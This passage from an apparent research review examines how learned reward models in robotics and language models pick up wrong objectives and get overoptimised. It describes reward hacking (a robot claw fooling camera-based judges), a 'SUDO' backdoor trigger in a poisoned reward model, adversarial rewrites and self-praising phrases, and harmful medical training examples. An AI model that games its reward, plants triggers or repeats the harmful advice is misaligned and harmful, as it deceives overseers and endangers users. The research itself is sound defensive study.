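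They also turned their explanation into a check that needs only the initial policy's attempts. It flags a reward model that scores a particular failure above the attempts that failure could replace. The check was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The drawer problem also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer openings rose from 8% to 24% of trials. An important limitation of the check is that someone has to think of the failure in advance and label it.

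Other current robot reward models are also unreliable on harder tasks. *Position* (2026) reports that three of them ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly when a robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52–62% when it used a tool. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on scores from a general vision-language model earned more and more predicted reward for assembling a nut but never completed the task.

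### Limits of small simulated tasks

These experiments show that reward misidentification happens and how, but they do not reliably indicate how common it is, because Tien and colleagues set out to find tasks that exhibit it. Learned rewards also worked well in HalfCheetah with enough data, in PointMaze and in the window task. However, a learned reward can lead to a good policy without having captured the goal. Shin (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that in many standard tasks with pre-recorded data, even a trivial reward leads to a good policy.

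Simulated tasks also have simple goals, because someone had to write down the true reward. McKinney and colleagues give HalfCheetah as an example of this limitation, since its true reward is essentially a weighted sum of the reward model's inputs. People use reward models mainly for goals that they cannot write down this way.

Synthetic judges are computed from the true reward, so experiments that use them also leave out the errors people make when they can't see everything the reward depends on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case in which people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

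Finally, most of the small reward models started without the prior knowledge that pretraining can supply. The network in Reacher received 13 numbers and the one in Feeding received 40, and nothing led either network to treat distance as more meaningful than signed position. Robometer's confusion between drawers suggests that scale alone does not solve the problem, but only experiments on language models can show how much pretraining reduces it.

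## Language-model experiments that vary the number of comparisons

The simulator's code gave the true reward for the robots, but no formula gives the true reward of an answer to a user's question, and human judgements are an expensive substitute. To trace how quality changes as optimisation increases, researchers have to judge responses at many levels of optimisation. The differences between levels can be small, so researchers would need a very large number of human labels to measure them.

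### The gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of the human judges. They called it the gold reward model, and treated its score as the true reward. Their experiments had four steps:

1. A policy writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scores both, and the researchers label the one with the higher score as preferred.
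3. They train a smaller reward model on these labels.
4. They optimise against the smaller model's score and use the gold model to measure how good the results really are.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The smaller reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and started from pretrained GPT-3 language models, so they had the prior knowledge that the small robot networks lacked. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.

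This design measures how well a reward model recovers a judge's standard from a limited number of labels, but it cannot test whether that standard is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that a gold model and a smaller reward model may make similar mistakes. Their labels also had no noise, unlike human labels.

### How the gold score rises and falls

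As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the curves with d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N,

gold score = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's score is set to zero. The constant α determines how quickly the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly optimisation eventually reduces it. Both must be estimated from experiments, separately for each method.

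For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. If α were 0.8 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 0.8 when d is 2, or when choosing from about 150 responses. It would fall to 0.6 by 22,000 responses. Halving β would double the height of the peak and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still worked at N = 60,000.

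Larger reward models reached higher peak gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The pattern is an average over many prompts, and single prompts don't always follow it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado. The learned reward model scored this answer at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer that described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

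Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Many changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

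Newer work has found the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training reward came from checklists of criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training reward's score rose to 72%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

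### Results with very few comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them only slightly improved the gold score. Above that number, all the models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

A reward model trained on few comparisons also receives few training updates, which could explain the poor results. To check this, the researchers made four training passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693.

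| Training data | Passes | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The extra passes did not improve the gold score, but four times as much data improved it substantially. The models therefore lacked information about the judge's preferences, which more training on the same labels could not provide.

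The figure of 2,000 applies to one set of models and a broad mixture of prompts. Surprisingly, larger models did not pass the threshold much earlier, though Gao and colleagues say that some of their other internal results contradict this. They found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, so developers had no way to calculate how much optimisation a given dataset could support.

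### An upper limit on the gain from M comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a formula. They prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses.
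- K is the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the probability that any given response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, there is a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ. For each prompt, a random share p of the pool is suitable. The starting policy chooses among the suitable responses without any information about their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy can use the comparisons. Marklund and colleagues use a similar model for their bound on safe rewards, but Aouad and colleagues bound how much reward a policy can gain and don't consider whether the result is safe.

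The limit from K follows from a standard inequality in information theory. If a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K, then for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

A policy can raise its average reward only by making high-reward responses more likely, and K limits how far it can do so. Because the inequality holds for every t, we can choose t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K).

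To derive the limit from M, Aouad and colleagues count responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward remains μ. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every labelled response could do no better than choose the best suitable one, or fall back on an unlabelled response if all of these were below average. The average of this maximum satisfies

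gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Because the argument allows the policy to know the labelled rewards exactly, the limit holds for noisy labels and for any way of fitting a reward model.

The logarithm appears because the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 1,000 draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9.

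When p = 1, every response suits every prompt. The limit from the data is then σ√(2 log 1,201), or about 3.8σ, with 600 comparisons, and about 5.2σ with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by little more than a third. Raising it to 6σ would take about 33 million comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare each one with every other, which uses no more than M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. If the labels are noisy, they rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. When K and the amount of data are both large, the gain is at least about

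σ √(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))})

This matches the upper limit when K is the tighter constraint. If data is the tighter constraint, the two can differ by a factor of up to about √2, because log √M is half of log M.

### Testing the formula on language models

To test how the gain depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from a different family of language models. The training data had 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, with 300 comparisons for each. They tested the reward models on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 generated responses to each.

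They evaluated each reward model at ten dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. At each size they tried best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tried reweighting the responses by exp(score / τ), which approximates ideal training with a KL penalty. They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M), with four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold scores that each curve explains, for some of these settings.

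| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The returns from more comparisons diminish sharply, as the theory implies, even when noise changes a third of the labels.

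The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. The results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model do not distinguish between them, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, statistical tests favour √log M. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. At about 13,400 comparisons, a log M curve has completed 50% of its total rise and a √log M curve 54%. The choice between them matters more when extrapolating. If the data increased another hundredfold, to 30 million comparisons, log M predicts a further gain of 74% of the rise already seen, and √log M predicts 59%.

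The experiment tests the shape of the relationship but not the height of the ceiling, because the researchers fitted a and b freely. It is also not obvious what p should be. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so the reward model had no labels for the responses it ranked and could only apply what it had learned from other prompts. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of this kind of generalisation. With N = 8,192, the KL divergence is about 8, so the limit from K is about 4.0σ. For data to remain the tighter limit up to 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be below about 0.005. The gold scores were also not normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that the researchers examined.

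The researchers added data by adding prompts. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had comparisons from all 1,000 prompts. The improvement therefore reflects both a larger sample and wider coverage. More labels on the same two prompts might have helped much less. The number of training updates also rose with the data, from one to 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that more updates alone help little, but they ran it on different models.

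### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Under the formula, allowing more KL divergence helps only until K reaches about log(1 + 2pM). Beyond that point, the number of comparisons limits further improvement. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify raising K by about 2.3.

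For best-of-N, the KL divergence is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so under the rule N can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who finds that best-of-100 works well with 10,000 comparisons could try best-of-1,000 with 100,000. The rule does not give the starting point, which depends on p, so developers still have to find one good setting by experiment, and they would need to do so separately for reinforcement learning. The experiment used a gold model and did not train any policies, so the rule has yet to be tested with human judges or with reinforcement learning.

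The warning against too much optimisation is based on experiments with real reward models, whose scores can be wrong in ways that the labels do not justify. The theorem does not explain why exceeding the limit would make responses worse. In its proof, the reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels, and optimising such a score harder can stop helping but cannot reduce the average true reward.

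Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting labels in rounds. They calculate that, for reinforcement learning, dividing the same total movement d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. They assume, but did not test, that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

### Selection on noise or a wrong objective?

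A falling gold score might mean that the reward model has learned the wrong objective, or only that optimisation selects responses whose scores happen to be too high. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers both cases. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish between them. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. One cause they give is too few observations to discover the true relationship.

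Gao and colleagues derived a formula for the case in which noise is the only problem. Let the learned score be X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is an independent error. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

expected gold score = learned score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the error and the gold score have equal variance, a response with a learned score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, and one with a learned score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. When the reward model is noisier, optimisation raises the gold score less, but the expected gold score always rises with the learned score, so noise of this kind cannot cause a decline. Because the measured gold scores did decline, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. Their example is a learned preference for longer answers, similar to that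 in the chatbot example.

The argument depends on the error having a normal distribution, or at least being small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If such an error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has much lighter tails, the very highest learned scores come almost entirely from error. The average true reward then returns to the level of the starting policy. Independent noise can therefore make the true reward rise and then fall, but not below where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the harm from optimising a measure depends on the tails of its error.

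Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of responses and random strings of text, and searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They conclude that the error in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably depended on the true reward, so the responses the reward model overrated most tended to be bad. They also mention other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

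A simple correlation between error and true reward would not be enough to make the true reward rise and then fall. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the two to be correlated but keep both normally distributed. The expected true reward is then a linear function of the learned score, so it cannot peak, and it still rises without limit as long as the true reward varies more than the error. A peak requires the relationship between error and true reward to change at high scores.

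*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which true reward rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. A policy has five possible outputs, and its average true reward before selection is 0.31. One output has a true reward of only 0.10 but a high learned score, and the policy produces it 0.5% of the time. Moderate selection mostly picks good outputs and raises the average true reward to about 0.68. Stronger selection picks the overrated output more often, and the average falls towards 0.10.

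The test for the robots was whether the learned reward ranked a worse policy above a better one. A learned reward with only simple noise passes, because a policy with a higher learned score is still better on average, though by less than the difference in learned scores. Beyond the peak, the learned reward fails because it scores the over-optimised policy above the policy at the peak, although the gold model ranks the peak policy higher. In this sense, the decline is a failure of objective in the reward model.

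It is harder to say whether the reward model has learned a coherent alternative goal, as the feeding robot's did. An average curve would look much the same whether the reward model consistently favoured long answers or made unrelated mistakes on different prompts. The tornado answer looks more like an isolated mistake. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking whether overrated responses share a feature, which neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues set out to do.

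### Methods without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also overoptimises, with the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They found the same pattern in two related methods, IPO and SLiC.

In one experiment, language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts under seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with ones written by people. As the models moved further from their starting point, the share of comparisons their summaries won rose and then fell. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under the IPO training method. Gao and colleagues' formulas for reinforcement learning and best-of-N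 sampling both fitted the results well, to about the same degree. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only problem.

With weak KL penalties, the DPO models did best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons. In DPO, every additional batch of comparisons also moves the policy further from its starting point, and the harm from moving too far can outweigh the benefit of the new information. This result is compatible with Aouad and colleagues' finding that more data helps, because they chose the best amount of optimisation separately for each dataset size.

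Rafailov and colleagues explain the problem by pointing out that DPO still contains a reward model. The policy's own probabilities imply a score for each response:

implied score = τ × log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. One label ranks A above B, another ranks B above A, and nobody has judged C. The training loss depends only on the gap between the implied scores of A and B, so it is lowest when the two scores are equal. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for all three can achieve this by giving A and B half each. The loss is just as low if the policy gives almost all the probability to C and splits the rest equally between A and B, so the data cannot rule out either outcome. Real preference datasets cover a minute fraction of possible responses, so they leave vastly more responses like C unjudged.

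To check that this happens in practice, the researchers trained a small network on a simple task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. A reward model can also overrate an unjudged response, but this does no harm until a separate optimiser finds that response. In DPO, the same training step that sets the implied score also changes the policy.

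Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that standard guarantees for DPO require data covering every policy the method might produce, including the bad ones, whereas pessimistic methods, like the one Zhu and colleagues analysed, need good coverage only of the policy they are meant to match. A DPO model's training statistics are also a poor guide to its quality. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurately a model's implied scores predicted preferences and how good its summaries were. Barla and colleagues likewise consider the loss on held-out comparisons an unreliable guide to when training should stop, so developers have to generate responses and judge their quality directly.

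## Tests of language reward models for reliance on the wrong features

The reward models that developers use in training are fitted to real judgements, so there is no gold score to check them against. Researchers can still test them on pairs of answers where the better answer is known. They change something that should not affect the ranking, then check whether the reward model still ranks the pair correctly.

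The size of the fall in accuracy helps to distinguish a wrong target from incompetence. A reward model that could not judge the changed answers at all would guess, and get about 50% of pairs right. A model that scores much lower than 50% must be consistently following some feature that now favours the worse answer. A fall from 95% to 70% is harder to interpret, because the new errors could come from confusion, a wrong target or both.

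### Rewriting answers without changing which is better

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, built such a test from RewardBench, a widely used collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They rewrote the pairs in 28 ways, which fall into three kinds:

- Controlled rewrites use a fixed template. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers, and another adds a random web address.
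- Natural rewrites imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, a language model's paraphrase, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back.
- Domain rewrites target code, mathematics or safety. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

Adding ten quotation marks to an answer makes it uglier, so a lower score might be justified. The main measure is therefore the ranking of the two answers, which should stay the same when both are changed in the same way.

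The researchers tested ten leading reward models, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge. Accuracy fell substantially for both large and small models. The misleading rewrites lowered accuracy the most, often to below 50%, but natural ones also caused large drops. Among the seven models that output a numerical score, the one that did best on the original pairs was no longer the best on 18 of the 28 rewrites.

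A reward model can do well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs for the wrong reason. The correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under the heading "# Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. A drop of this size would occur if the model judged about 22% of the pairs by format alone and the rest by content. Format looks like a spurious feature here, although the model clearly did not rely on it alone.

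Other drops may show only incompetence. One rewrite shifts every letter of the prompt two places along the alphabet, and a reward model that cannot decode the question is unlikely to judge the answers well. Wu and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, so their results do not show whether more comparisons would have reduced any of these drops.

### Training for consistent scores

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains human ratings of individual answers. For a prompt x, an answer y with rating s, and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

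(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term keeps the score r close to the human rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. If an answer has a human rating of 4, and the model scores it 4 but its paraphrase 3, the first term is 0 and, with α = 10, the second is 10.

| RewardBench category | Standard training, original pairs | Standard training, rewritten pairs | Consistency training, original pairs | Consistency training, rewritten pairs |
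|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from original to rewritten pairs shrank in every category, but partly because the new model did worse on the original pairs. In the safety category, this was the only reason, since accuracy on rewritten pairs also fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 contains no examples specifically about safety. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings as the originals helped less than the consistency term.

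The training used only paraphrases, but it also helped with very different rewrites. In one, the prompt begins with the better answer in quotation marks, followed by an instruction to ignore it. The standard model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, so it was systematically giving the quoted answer lower scores. With α = 10, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 65.8%. A policy could not exploit this weakness, however, because it does not write the prompts.

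Wu and colleagues also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, and to select answers for training a policy. According to two language-model judges, the consistency-trained reward model led to better answers than the standard one, with a win rate of up to 59%. One judge had also written the paraphrases, but the other came from a different developer and gave similar results.

### Target and spoiler features

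Rewriting can test only the features that a researcher thinks to change. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, started instead from the training data. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the dialogues in HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were target features, which the developers wanted the reward model to learn. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which it might learn by accident. They then fitted the equation

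score = constant for the prompt + Σ β × (1 if the text has the feature, 0 if not)

The weight β, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

They applied this to two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The first was trained on data for question answering, summarization and instruction following, and the second on the same kinds of data plus HH-RLHF. Harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The first model therefore scored harmful text higher than otherwise similar harmless text. It seems to have learned the wrong target because its training data covered harmlessness poorly, and adding relevant comparisons reversed this preference.

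The second model still gave eloquence about two-fifths as much weight as harmlessness. This alone does not show that the model learned the wrong target, because people may value eloquence and an imprint is only a correlation. The researchers also rewrote dialogues to sound more positive, which made the model more likely to disagree with the human label. This is better evidence that the model relies on tone, because the researchers changed tone directly.

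Even on its own training data, the second model disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs, compared with 43% for the first model. Some of these disagreements may come from wrong or ambiguous labels rather than errors by the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with it, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. The study compared models trained on different datasets but did not vary the number of comparisons from any one dataset.

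### What reward models memorise

A large enough reward model can fit even a mistaken label by memorising it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and absent from the other five. Its counterfactual memorisation is

average probability of the correct choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

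If a reward model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.95 after training on a pair and 0.60 without training on it, the pair's memorisation is 0.35. The researchers used two sets of human comparisons, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000). They related the results to 84 features of each answer and to information about the people who labelled the pairs.

Memorisation was concentrated on easy pairs, where people had strongly preferred one answer. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the predicted gap on a correctly ranked pair grows, so training pushes the model to keep widening the gap on easy pairs. One would expect a good reward model to generalise to such pairs without having seen them and to memorise only difficult exceptions.

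PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of a reward model's performance was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but could pick up their styles. People preferred some language models' answers more often than others, so style helped predict the labels. Style was misleading when people preferred an answer from a language model that usually did worse, and accuracy on such pairs dropped sharply if the training data had not included them. Which language model wrote an answer is a wrong feature to rely on, because people chose between answers without knowing where they came from. When judging unseen pairs, the reward models also relied too heavily on length and on whether an answer complied with the request.

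In Community, every answer to a given prompt came from the same language model, so the reward models could not use the language model's identity to predict which answer a person preferred. They did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, but their English proficiency and topics were similar to everyone else's. It is unclear whether the reward models had failed to learn a shared standard or the second group had different preferences. Every subset held about four-fifths of the data, so the study cannot show how memorisation changes with the number of comparisons.

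### Unstable features inside the reward model

These studies relate scores to features that people can name in the text, whereas *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines features that a reward model computes internally. A reward model represents each word of an answer as a list of thousands of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original list from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in the longer list. Because so few of these entries are nonzero at once, each tends to correspond to a single recognisable concept.

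*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses three ways to reverse a correct ranking:

- **Targeted paraphrase.** A program finds the words that most affect the score, and GPT-4o replaces them with similar ones. This repeats until the ranking changes.
- **Added phrases.** The better answer gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a statement that it is helpful and safe.
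- **Hidden trigger.** The word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses the rankings of a reward model whose training data included 10% poisoned examples.

The sparse features made such changes much easier to detect. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, a leading open reward model, a classifier using the model's ordinary internal activations distinguished paraphrased pairs from unchanged ones with 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A classifier using the sparse features reached 95%.

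The paper also tests two corrections that work without modifying the reward model. One suppresses the sparse features that the changes activate most. The other adds a weighted sum of sparse features to the score, with weights trained so that the sum restores the correct order on changed pairs and stays near zero on unchanged ones. The table gives results on harmlessness pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the change and incorrectly after it.

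| Change, reward model | Rankings restored by suppression | Unchanged pairs still correct | Rankings restored by learned correction | Unchanged pairs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted paraphrase, Skywork-Llama | 29.5% | 85.8% | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Added phrases, Skywork-Llama | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Hidden trigger, poisoned model | 95.1% | 95.6% | 21.3% | 97.7% |

The learned correction barely changed Skywork-Llama's score on the broader test *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), but suppression lowered it from 87% to about 81%. Each method restored fewer than a third of the rankings that paraphrasing had reversed.

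The added phrases show reliance on a wrong feature, since the score depended on what an answer said about its own quality. A policy could learn to add such phrases. The paraphrases are harder to interpret because a program searched each pair for a weak point, which could be an isolated error rather than part of a consistent rule. The hidden trigger reflects deliberate sabotage rather than a shortage of data. The study did not vary the amount of data or train a policy.

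### Values inherited from the pretrained model

When the training comparisons don't determine which answer should score higher, a reward model's scores may depend on the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found clear differences between reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) as the whole answer to a question. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, one Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, favoured "Freedom".

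To see whether the pattern was general, they tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "capability", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. This reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before any training to follow instructions.

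Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical settings and 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from one source. The gap in values between the two models in a pair shrank as the data increased, and was largely gone at roughly 100,000 comparisons. In another run, with 77,000 comparisons from a different source, the gap narrowed early and then stabilised about a third of the way through training, and a second pass over the same comparisons did not close it.

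Some differences remained even with large datasets. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. There was also a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities. The researchers examined only a few kinds of value, so removing other differences could take more data.

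The result shows that something other than the comparisons determined part of the target, and that this influence was greater when there were fewer comparisons. Developers who collect 10,000 labels may therefore be choosing some of their system's values when they choose a base model. Few people would call either "Love" or "Freedom" a wrong answer, so the result does not show a wrong target like the feeding robot's.

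Reward models also inherit competence from their base models. Malik and colleagues found that small reward models built from Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than Llama-based reward models ten times their size.

### A thousand pairs of bad advice

A small, narrow set of comparisons can also override what a reward model has already learned. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two Skywork reward models that had learned from 26 million comparisons and trained them further on only 1,000 pairs. The pairs all came from one field, either medical or financial advice, and the labels always favoured the harmful answer. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The answer labelled as better tells the parents they usually don't need to hurry to an emergency department, while the other tells them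 to have a doctor see her that day.

The researchers then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home repairs. A different language model wrote these pairs, so that the reward models could not succeed by recognising one writer's style. The reward models never scored the harmful answer higher before the extra training, but afterwards they scored it higher in about 88% to 96% of pairs, mostly in fields that the training had not covered.

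Puri and Prakash also trained the language models that these reward models were built from. They used either supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers alone or DPO on the full pairs. The table shows how often each model rated the harmful answer higher.

| Base model, field of training pairs | Language model before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model after training |
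|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The comparison is loose because a language model doesn't output a score, so the researchers used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, which also depends on how natural the wording is. The language models changed much less in what they wrote. On eight open-ended questions, those trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies between 1.2% and 8% of the time, and those trained with DPO gave none in 800 replies.

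This is the clearest case of a language reward model learning the wrong target. The Llama-based model trained on medical pairs favoured the harmful advice far too consistently to be choosing at random, and it kept most of its ability to judge answers. It scored 78.5% on RewardBench 2, down from 83.8% but still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9%, so this standard benchmark would have given little warning of the problem.

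The training pairs were consistent with both "harmful medical advice is better" and "harmful advice is better", and the reward model learned something close to the second rule. However, on pairs about the eight open-ended questions, the Llama-based models favoured the harmful answer in only 17% of cases after medical training and 37% after financial training.

A control experiment helped separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of narrow training. The researchers trained the Llama-based model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. This model favoured harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, but the training still cut the average gap between its scores for sound and harmful answers from 37 points to 3.

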